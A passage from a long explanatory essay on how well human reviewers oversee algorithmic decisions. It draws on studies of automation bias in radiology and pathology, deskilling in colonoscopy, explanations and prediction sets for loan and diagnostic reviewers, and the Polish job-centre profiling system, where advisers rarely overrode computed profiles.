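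The two studies measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Dratsch and colleagues. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicts the average benefit from an AI that is usually about right. The AI's prediction was within 20 points of the right answer in 176,130 of the judgements they analysed, and in these it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. It was more than 80 points off in only 371, and in these it increased their error by nearly 17 points. Experienced radiologists could be better at resisting those few large errors without this showing up in the average. The dividing line of six years is also low, so the upper half would include many radiologists with far less experience than the veterans in the Cologne experiment.

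Yu and colleagues found that AI predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount. This seems to conflict with the missed cancers in the British study, but the two studies used different measures. The British study counted missed cancers, while Yu and colleagues averaged distances between probabilities over 15 conditions. They also warn against using their result to draw conclusions about how AI misleads people.

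Expertise in the task seems to predict who will resist wrong advice somewhat better than years of experience do. In the experiments Gaube and colleagues published in 2021 as *Do as AI say*, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject wrong diagnostic advice, but those with less expertise in the task tended to agree with it more. Physicians also followed wrong advice whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a human colleague. So some of what looks like automation bias is probably ordinary deference to a second opinion, and teaching people about the flaws of AI won't necessarily correct it.

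A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The non-radiologists benefited from correct advice. The radiologists were already accurate on most cases, so the advice helped them little. An organisation that gives AI to non-specialists may therefore see the largest improvement among the people least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

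Findings in the wider literature are also inconsistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 34 studies that looked at expertise. In nine, AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, in six it helped non-experts more, and in two it helped experts more. Ten studies examined what clinicians did with the advice, and their results were mixed.

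Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the particular AI system, on cases that resemble the local patients, before deciding whether that radiologist should use it. The imaginary bank in the previous section recorded that an analyst had worked in lending for four years and had passed a test on cases the model handles badly. By the same reasoning, the test is better evidence than the four years, provided that it includes wrong outputs and nobody tells the analyst which ones they are.

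### Three things a reviewer can know

"Competence" covers at least three kinds of knowledge, and a person can easily have one without the others. The first is knowledge of the domain, such as what an early cancer looks like in dense tissue. The second is knowledge of how the system fails, such as which kinds of cancer this version of the software tends to miss on this hospital's machines. The third is knowledge of statistics, which the reviewer needs to understand what a score means and how often to expect an error.

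The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), gives a good example of statistical expertise: knowing that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. The chance depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that a tool flags 90% of them along with 5% of the healthy women. It flags 54 women with cancer and 497 without, so a flagged woman has roughly a 10% chance of having cancer. Of the 9,449 women it doesn't flag, six have cancer. A reader would go through about 1,600 unflagged mammograms for each cancer the tool missed, which helps explain why people stop searching them properly. It also means that a long run of correct all-clears is poor evidence that the next one is right.

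Researchers can't randomly assign doctors to 15 years of practice, so most of the evidence on domain knowledge comes from comparing people who have it with people who don't. This makes it uncertain whether the knowledge itself causes any differences between them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors with **general training in AI**. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

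The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, and both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the errors did not lower scores in those three cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

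Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors immune to the chatbot's errors. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. It also doesn't show that a chatbot with errors is worse than no chatbot, because the comparison group had correct advice.

KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, credits "a structured AI literacy intervention" with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. It appears to refer to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan. According to the trial's registry entry, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), all participants were to complete at least ten hours of training, and the trial compared doctors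 who had access to ChatGPT-4o with doctors who did not. If so, the gain measures the effect of giving trained doctors a chatbot and provides little evidence about the effect of the training.

The evidence is better for telling doctors **where a system is likely to fail**, although the relevant trial did this on screen rather than in a classroom. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that three other language models had produced. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

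That is a real improvement, though an imprecise one. The benchmark figure is the closest thing to statistical help in any of these trials, but the doctors got it together with the traffic light, so its separate effect is unknown. The traffic light is also another automated recommendation. A doctor who looks harder at red cases may look less carefully at green ones, and would then be less likely to catch a mistake that all the models make.

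The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues also received some instruction of this kind. Before the experiment they took an introduction to the AI and saw examples of its predictions, but the large errors still misled them. A handful of examples is probably not enough to learn how a system tends to behave.

A reviewer's knowledge of a system can also go out of date. In an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the radiologist Paola Clauser points out that an update to the AI or to the mammography machine can change the AI's performance, and that even experienced readers who are used to good results may not notice. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line each time they disagree with the AI, so that after a year they know where it fails in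 their department. The log would be useful and take little effort, but it would miss the errors a reader makes by following the AI, because those involve no disagreement. Only cases with known answers, or cancers that turn up later, can reveal those errors.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers who rarely work without the system may also lose some of their competence. The study that made this worry prominent was of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared colonoscopies that doctors at Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, across 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least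 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A fall of six points, or about a fifth, is large. But the study was observational, and a before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed at the same time, such as the patients or the workload. The result also depends on which patients doctors examined without AI. If doctors reserved the software for patients they thought more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find, and the rate would have dropped without any loss of skill.

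*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
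|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected that improvement to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found that almost none of it did. The software found polyps for the beginners without teaching them to do it themselves, so working alongside a good system doesn't seem to build domain knowledge.

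For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figures correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the Norwegian data just about rule out a loss of that size, if we set aside the studies' different outcome measures. The evidence on beginners is weaker because some of them performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, in one case only 14. The Norwegian study has no control group either, and beginners may improve enough over two years of practice to hide a loss.

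The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm might then be a habit, such as looking around less because they expect the software to mark anything important, and it might fade once the software is gone.

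This matters for the most popular remedy, scheduling regular work without the AI. The Polish doctors were already doing some procedures with AI and some without, and the decline appeared in the ones without. If the decline was real, an occasional unaided session isn't enough to prevent it. A longer block might be, since the Norwegian doctors performed at their old level over a phase meant to include at least 100 colonoscopies. Neither study tested a schedule, so any specific number of unaided cases per month would be a guess.

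Unaided practice on real patients can also lead to missed findings. In Norway, inexperienced doctors would have found polyps in fewer colonoscopies without the AI. Breast radiologists can avoid this risk by practising on old mammograms whose outcomes are known. A department could include cancers that its own AI has missed, have staff read some of the mammograms with the AI's output and some without, and tell them afterwards what they overlooked. This would exercise their domain knowledge and teach them how the system fails, and the results would show whether their unaided reading was getting worse.

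Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading in daily work before opening the AI's output. This gives them some unaided practice on every mammogram without withholding the AI from anyone. If they also have to record that first reading, any later change becomes visible, and a service that uses arbitration could send the disagreement there. The process takes longer, and a radiologist who knows that the AI will check the image may search it less carefully than one working without AI.

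## What reviewers do when they see the reasons behind a score

A radiologist who checks an AI's reading can look at the same mammogram, but a loan officer may have only a score, which leaves little to apply expertise to. An employer can add four kinds of information to the reviewer's screen. The table illustrates them with the couple whose bank refused them a loan because the man would have no income until his pension started, supposing that the bank used a statistical model.

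| What the reviewer sees | In the couple's case | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The raw inputs | Age, savings, monthly income of zero, size of the loan | Whether the data are correct and complete |
| The factors that drove the output | "No current income" lowered the score most | Whether the reasons fit this applicant and each other |
| The model's uncertainty | The model has seen few applicants like these two | Whether the case deserves a closer look |
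| Facts the model never had | The severance agreement | Whether the output still makes sense once someone takes the new facts into account |

The last row includes the soft information that an adviser picks up in conversation. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), this information makes loan officers more valuable. In breast screening, the row can include a woman's earlier mammograms.

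A reviewer who knows the main factor behind a score can tell which missing facts to look for. The severance agreement matters because the refusal depends on income. If the refusal depended on an earlier default, the agreement would probably change nothing, and the adviser could skip the phone call. But a list of factors only describes how the model arrived at its score, so the list can be accurate even when the decision is wrong.

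### Loan evaluators who could see the model's main factors

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment that varied two rows of this table. In its four arms, human evaluators judged loan applications with limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the research page of Tian Lu of Arizona State University, the evaluators first decided on their own, then made a final decision after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone.

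In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that showing evaluators the model's key factors did not make them disagree with it substantially more often, but their overrides were more accurate. Evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers, without a significant increase in approved loans that later defaulted.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong and the evaluators override 100 of its recommendations. If 40 overrides correct an error and 60 spoil a correct recommendation, the lender ends up with 120 wrong decisions, 20 more than without evaluators. If seeing the factors changes that split to 60 corrected errors and 40 spoiled recommendations, the number of wrong decisions falls to 80, although the evaluators still disagree with the algorithm 10% of the time.

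The proposed mechanism is that evaluators noticed when the model's factors contradicted each other. Wang and colleagues call this algorithm self-contradiction, and find that it both triggers disagreement and helps evaluators disagree at the right time. Suppose the screen lists a high income as a reason to approve a loan, and a loan that is large relative to income as a reason to refuse it. These can both be true if the applicant wants to borrow a lot. If the loan is small, at least one must be wrong, and the evaluator has good reason to suspect an error in the data. But the evaluator can only notice this if the size of the loan is also visible.

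Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because they made decisions differently from it, but these differences did not improve the final decisions. Hiring people who think differently from the model is therefore not enough, because they will object more often but may well object to the wrong things. Lu also says that excessive disagreement made decisions worse, as one would expect when the algorithm was already highly accurate.

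ASU News introduces the study as evidence that loan officers do better when someone encourages them to question the AI. But the design described in the paper's abstract tests only the effect of what evaluators could see, not the effect of encouragement. The interview gives no figures for the change in disagreement or wrongful rejections, so the effect could be large or small.

According to Lu's research page, showing the factors reduced the benefit of combining evaluators and algorithm when evaluators had limited information about the applicant, and increased it when they had rich information. The published abstract includes only the finding that the benefit varied across the four arms. If the pattern holds, a plausible reason is that evaluators with little information have nothing to check the factors against, so the explanation mostly makes the recommendation more persuasive, whether or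 not it is right.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) similarly found, in a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company, that evaluators improved on the algorithm only when they had both a large amount of information and explanations. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), the short version of an application showed evaluators 12 items, such as income, home ownership and payment history. The long version added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant visited malls or cinemas. With the long version, 10.6% of loans defaulted when people decided alone, 5.2% when the algorithm decided alone, and 3.1% when people decided with the algorithm and its explanations.

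That is two fewer defaults per 100 loans than with the algorithm alone. But a lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, so these figures don't show whether the improvement came at the expense of good borrowers. *The Power of Disagreement* is stronger on this point because it counts both correct approvals and correct refusals. Lu and Zhang do report that explanations combined with rich information narrowed gender gaps. The algorithm had treated spending on online games as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and evaluators who saw this partly corrected for it.

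### Why radiologists gained more from facts than from predictions

Wang and colleagues varied how much of the applicant's file the evaluators could see. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the value of facts that the AI did not have. Radiologists judged chest X-rays in four conditions, with the image alone or with the addition of the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, or both. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a website that summarises research, the study included 227 professional radiologists and 324 cases. Yu and colleagues used the same X-rays to find that years of experience don't predict who benefits from AI.

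Clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though they contained useful information. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes radiologists made when combining the predictions with their own judgement. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen.

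Reviewers who treat an AI's report as independent of their own judgment can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI then reports pneumonia, which would normally multiply the odds by four. A radiologist who treats the report as separate evidence arrives at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. But the report is partly based on the same shadow. If the shadow accounts for a factor of two, only the other factor of two is new, and the correct odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%.

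A clinical history contains things the image can't show, such as three days of fever, so a radiologist is much less likely to count the same evidence twice. Radiologists also routinely combine histories with images, but few have much practice at discounting a prediction for its overlap with their own impression.

The finding that radiologists underweight AI seems to clash with the British screening study, in which readers missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them. The two are compatible if people give the AI a small weight whatever its prediction. Take a radiologist whose final estimate is always three parts their own and one part the AI's:

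- The right answer is 80, the radiologist says 70 and the AI says 80. The final estimate is 72.5, so the AI has reduced the error by 2.5 points.
- The right answer is 5, the radiologist says 10 and the AI says 90. The final estimate is 30, so the AI has increased the error by 20 points.

This radiologist gives too little weight to a good prediction and too much to a terrible one. Changing the weight for all cases would make one of these problems worse. The radiologist needs a way to tell good predictions from terrible ones, and a prediction without reasons doesn't provide it.

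*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs when they don't know how an AI produces its advice, cites two papers that found evidence of this underweighting, one of them by Agarwal and colleagues.

The underweighting may fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether individual readings were right. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while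 others accepted nearly all of them, and it seems unlikely that both groups were right.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist using AI. People would then oversee the AI's cases by monitoring its aggregate results, since nobody would check each image. I think the conclusion is right for predictions shown without explanation, like those they tested, but the lending experiments suggest that it might not hold where reviewers can see what a prediction depends on.

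### Explanations that did not expose a biased model

The best evidence against relying on explanations comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023). The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models tended to diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

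| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The biased model lowered their accuracy by eleven points, and adding heat maps to explain its output recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out that heat maps help somewhat. Even with a gain of 7.2 points, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no AI.

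These clinicians had plenty of information about each patient, so the trial counts against concluding from the lending experiments that rich information and explanations are enough. I suspect that the type of explanation accounts for much of the difference. An evaluator can check "large loan relative to income" against the file. A coloured patch over part of a lung shows only which area influenced the model, and the clinician has to work out what feature in that area mattered and whether it supports the diagnosis. Most of the participants weren't radiologists, which would have made this harder. An explanation that gave the patient's age as the only factor would have exposed the flaw in the pneumonia model at once, but a heat map can only highlight areas of the X-ray.

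Heat maps don't seem to add much in other settings either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated another kind of heat map as understandable and trustworthy. A hospital that asks its staff whether they like the explanations could easily get favorable answers about a feature that doesn't help them catch errors.

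Some studies find that explanations improve accuracy, but this can happen only because people follow the advice more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that led clinicians to accept all advice would have appeared to work very well. To find out whether explanations help reviewers disagree, researchers have to include wrong outputs, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

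### Prediction sets and other displays of uncertainty

A display of uncertainty shows how likely the model is to be wrong, without giving the model's reasons. The simplest version is a percentage next to the output. A more elaborate one is the *prediction set*, a list of every answer the model can't confidently rule out. A long list is a sign that the reviewer should look harder.

The usual method for building such lists is conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives probabilities for the three diagnoses above, and wants the list to contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

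1. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose diagnosis it knows and who played no part in training the model.
2. For each patient, it records how much probability the model failed to give the right diagnosis. If the patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the value is 0.30.
3. It sorts the 99 values from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. (The rule is to multiply the number of patients plus one by 90%, and round up if necessary.) Say this value is 0.80.
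4. For each new patient, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | COPD | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia |
| B | 50% | 38% | 12% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 36% | 34% | 30% | All three |

A system that showed only its top answer would give "pneumonia" for all three patients. With the sets, a doctor can see that patient B needs a test to distinguish pneumonia from heart failure, and that the model is almost no help for patient C.

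The 90% is an average over patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble the 99 old ones. It doesn't apply separately to lists of each length. For example, out of 1,000 patients, 600 might get a list with one diagnosis, 300 a list with two and 100 a list with all three. The lists of three can't be wrong. If 10 of the lists of two and 90 of the lists of one leave out the right diagnosis, 90% of all the lists are right, as the hospital asked. But 15% of the one-item lists are wrong, and a busy doctor is most likely to relax about the patients who get them.

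The average can also hide a biased model. If a tenth of patients are over 80 and half of their lists are wrong, 90% of the hospital's lists are still right overall if about 94% of the other patients' lists are right.

Trials with people have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared prediction sets with a display of the model's top answer or top few answers. For easy images, the sets were no better than the simpler displays and sometimes worse. They helped most with images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging because reviewers can contribute most on unfamiliar cases, but the 90% guarantee no longer applies to those cases.

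*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) tested a stricter arrangement with 2,751 participants. People who could choose only from the answers in the set did better than people who could choose any answer. In terms of the earlier formula, participants who went outside the set made more false overrides than good ones. A hospital should still hesitate to copy this arrangement. A 90% set omits the right diagnosis for one patient in ten, so a doctor who must choose from it is certain to be wrong about those patients, including any whose diagnosis is obvious from the history. The result applies more to people labelling images, who have no facts that the model lacks.

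Prediction sets can also help some groups more than others and so widen differences in accuracy between them, as Cresswell and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with human participants (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*). Adjusting the sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group made this worse, probably because groups that the model handles badly then get larger, less useful sets. Making the sets similar in size across groups worked better.

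None of these three studies tested professionals on decisions they make for a living. The closest recent evidence is the trial in which doctors using ChatGPT-5.1 did better when the screen showed a benchmark score and a traffic light. The trial supports showing doctors where a system is unreliable, but a traffic light differs from a prediction set and may work for different reasons.

### Getting the information to the reviewer

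Even an employer who accepts all this may be unable to show reviewers what they need, because vendors often treat the way they compute a score as a trade secret. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy has to submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

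But that right belongs to the applicant. A loan officer who wants to know why the same score is low depends on the employer having negotiated for the reasons when it bought the system. The AI Act requires that overseers can interpret the output, but this doesn't clearly entitle them to the main factors in every case. Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving those factors out, since a vendor can list the three that most lowered a score without revealing the full formula. US lenders have long had to give refused applicants specific reasons, and companies still sell credit scores there.

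The vendor's interface can be an obstacle even when nothing is secret. If the score appears in one program and the applicant's bank statements in another, the reviewer has to find the statements and compare the two by hand. For banks that rely on free text from applicants, a newer problem is heavy use of language models to write it. Lu's research page describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, while the researchers varied the share written with help from a language model. At 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults didn't change. At 60–75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort, became more reluctant to approve and made worse decisions.

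Reading the items also takes time. At five seconds each, the 12 items in the short microloan application take one minute and the 70 or so in the long version take about six, before the evaluator examines any factor or phones anyone. In the imaginary bank with 600 red lights a day, each analyst had about three minutes per case, enough to read about half of the long list. The bank could show only the items that the model weighted most heavily, but analysts would then find it harder to notice what the model left out.

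## Why Polish job centre staff almost never changed a computed profile

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had met each person and had formal authority to overrule the result. They mainly lacked time, but they also had reason to fear the consequences of an override, so the case doesn't fully isolate the effect of time.

### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

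When the labour ministry began work on the system in 2012, Poland had more than two million registered unemployed and little money to help them. In 2011, fewer than 13% took part in an employment programme. The law gave priority to groups such as young people, single parents and the long-term unemployed, but these groups made up about 90% of those registered, so staff had a lot of discretion over who got help. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, critics found this opaque and complained that offices favoured people with better skills.

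*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes profiling software that used a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the person's record, including age, gender and education, and the adviser chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers (HIIG).

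The software then scored answers, or combinations of answers, from 0 to 8 points, with more points meaning a person was harder to employ. It added the points separately for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied the sums by coefficients, and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. The ministry refused to publish the formula because it expected people to game it.

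| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active people who needed little support | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 2–5% |
| II | People who needed support | The full range, including training and subsidised jobs, if the office had the money | About two thirds |
| III | People far from the labour market | Special programmes and outsourced services, which were hardly available | About 30% |

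The shares, which come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, changed over the years, but the difference in treatment was large throughout. According to Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), referrals to work placements made up 9.9% of the help that offices gave people in profile II and 0.8% of the help they gave people in profile III. People in profile III didn't have to look for work, which suited some of them.

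Anyone who refused profiling lost their status as unemployed, and could lose the free health insurance that came with it. People could ask the office to profile them again, but the law gave them no separate right of appeal against a profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) accepted the lack of a separate appeal in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018). The ministry had argued that an appeal body would have to assess a conversation that nobody had recorded. Without a separate appeal, the adviser's review was the main protection against a wrong profile.

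### How often advisers refused, and why so rarely

Early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch show that advisers overrode the software in just under 1% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of corrected profiles below 4%. The two figures may cover different periods.

AlgorithmWatch says the main reason was that staff lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and adds that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Staff had to write a justification only when they changed the computed profile, which made both problems worse.

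The interview could easily use up the time for review. If an adviser has ten minutes per person and spends half a minute on each of the 16 questions, two minutes remain to consider whether the profile fits, write a justification if it doesn't, and end the meeting. Actual caseloads are hard to determine. The job centres' software had just over 20,000 users in 2020, which would mean about 100 people per user at the unemployment level of 2012. But the software was also used for the offices' other work, such as registrations and benefits, so the number per adviser must have been considerably higher.

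Overrides also conflicted with one of the ministry's reasons for introducing profiling, which was to make decisions more uniform across offices it didn't directly control. The ministry gave advisers the final decision, but in 2015 it reported with approval that the algorithm's prompts had greatly reduced the variation between employees. An office manager who took the aim of uniformity seriously would have had little reason to encourage overrides.

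The offices' finances probably also discouraged staff from changing profiles. Flaszyńska writes that offices received bonuses for getting many of their clients into work, and that poorly paid staff often regarded these bonuses as a fourteenth monthly salary. Moving someone from profile III to profile II could add a hard-to-place person to the group that the office was trying to get into jobs. The move also only let that person apply for help, which the office might not be able to afford. An adviser could reasonably conclude that the change wasn't worth the paperwork.

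Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it openly but sometimes worked around it, for example by influencing the profile through the answers they entered. A woman might register because she wanted a job and also needed health insurance, but the questionnaire allowed only one main reason, and the scoring treated insurance as a sign of lower employability. An adviser who thought she belonged in profile II could enter the job as her main reason. This took no extra time and needed no justification, and it would appear in the statistics as agreement with the software.

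So the official rate understates how often advisers disagreed. The ministry also learned less from their disagreement than it could have, because a changed answer leaves no record that the formula worked badly for someone.

### Whether the profiles were simply right

As with the Spanish police officers who nearly always followed VioGén, the advisers may have rarely overridden the software because it was rarely wrong.

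The profiles are unlikely to have been so accurate that staff rarely needed to change them. The ministry set the cut-offs to divide people in fixed proportions, at first 20% in profile I, 60% in II and 20% in III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that it did no statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work. In 2015 the ministry quietly adjusted the formula to aim for 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed.

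Nothing about those people had changed, so if each had one suitable profile, either the old formula or the new one misclassified them. At least one of the formulas must therefore have misclassified 5% or more of all unemployed people. Even if every change advisers made was justified, they corrected fewer than 4%. The argument is weaker for people near a cut-off, because the law drew no sharp boundaries and either profile might have served them equally well.

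There is also direct evidence that the inputs were bad. In most of the job centres it inspected, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions (summarised by Flaszyńska). The suggested answers also left room for interpretation, which the auditors concluded could lead to the wrong profile. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) judged the data unreliable and the statistical model misapplied. The questionnaire had leaked onto the internet, and some people deliberately gave false answers to get profile III so that the office would leave them alone.

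In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said that profiling didn't help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. These answers are weaker evidence than they look that staff disagreed with the computed profiles, because 87.8% of the centres objected to the list of services allowed in each profile. An adviser could agree that a man belonged in profile III and still think it absurd that the rules allowed him almost no services. Changing his profile would have been a way to get around those rules, not to correct the software.

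The ministry could have estimated how many profiles were wrong by having two other advisers interview each person in a random sample, with plenty of time and without seeing the computed profile. If those advisers agreed with each other much more often than with the software, the software was probably making errors that ordinary review missed. The ministry could also have compared offices, which would have been cheaper. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively decided in many areas, while elsewhere it was one part of a broader assessment. If offices overrode the profiles of similar people at very different rates, that would suggest the rate depended more on the office than on the quality of the profiles.

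Later employment is a poor test of whether people in profile III were hard to employ. Most were still on the register after their help ended, but they had received much less help, so the profile may have contributed to the outcome it predicted.

Profiling ended because of a legal objection, not a dispute over its accuracy. The Constitutional Tribunal objected that the ministry had specified the personal data for profiling in a regulation, when only a statute could do so. Parliament then abolished profiling, and offices stopped assigning profiles on 15 June 2019. They could still use a revised questionnaire as an optional aid, which now let people answer in their own words.

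### What time pressure does to a reviewer

Researchers can't separate the effect of time from the effects of fear, bonuses and paperwork in the Polish case. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on cognitive limits and neglected such workplace conditions. Experiments can isolate the effect of time by varying it, but they leave out these conditions.

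In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse, because the experts relied more heavily on the bad advice.

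This effect is milder than one might expect, but the experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, a step that a hurried reviewer is likely to skip. The Polish advisers could at least form an impression during the interview, but nothing required them to choose a profile before the software did.

People also respond differently to the same deadline. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave participants logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how useful each kind was, and participants who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who didn't. An average time per case can therefore be enough for one reviewer and too little for another.

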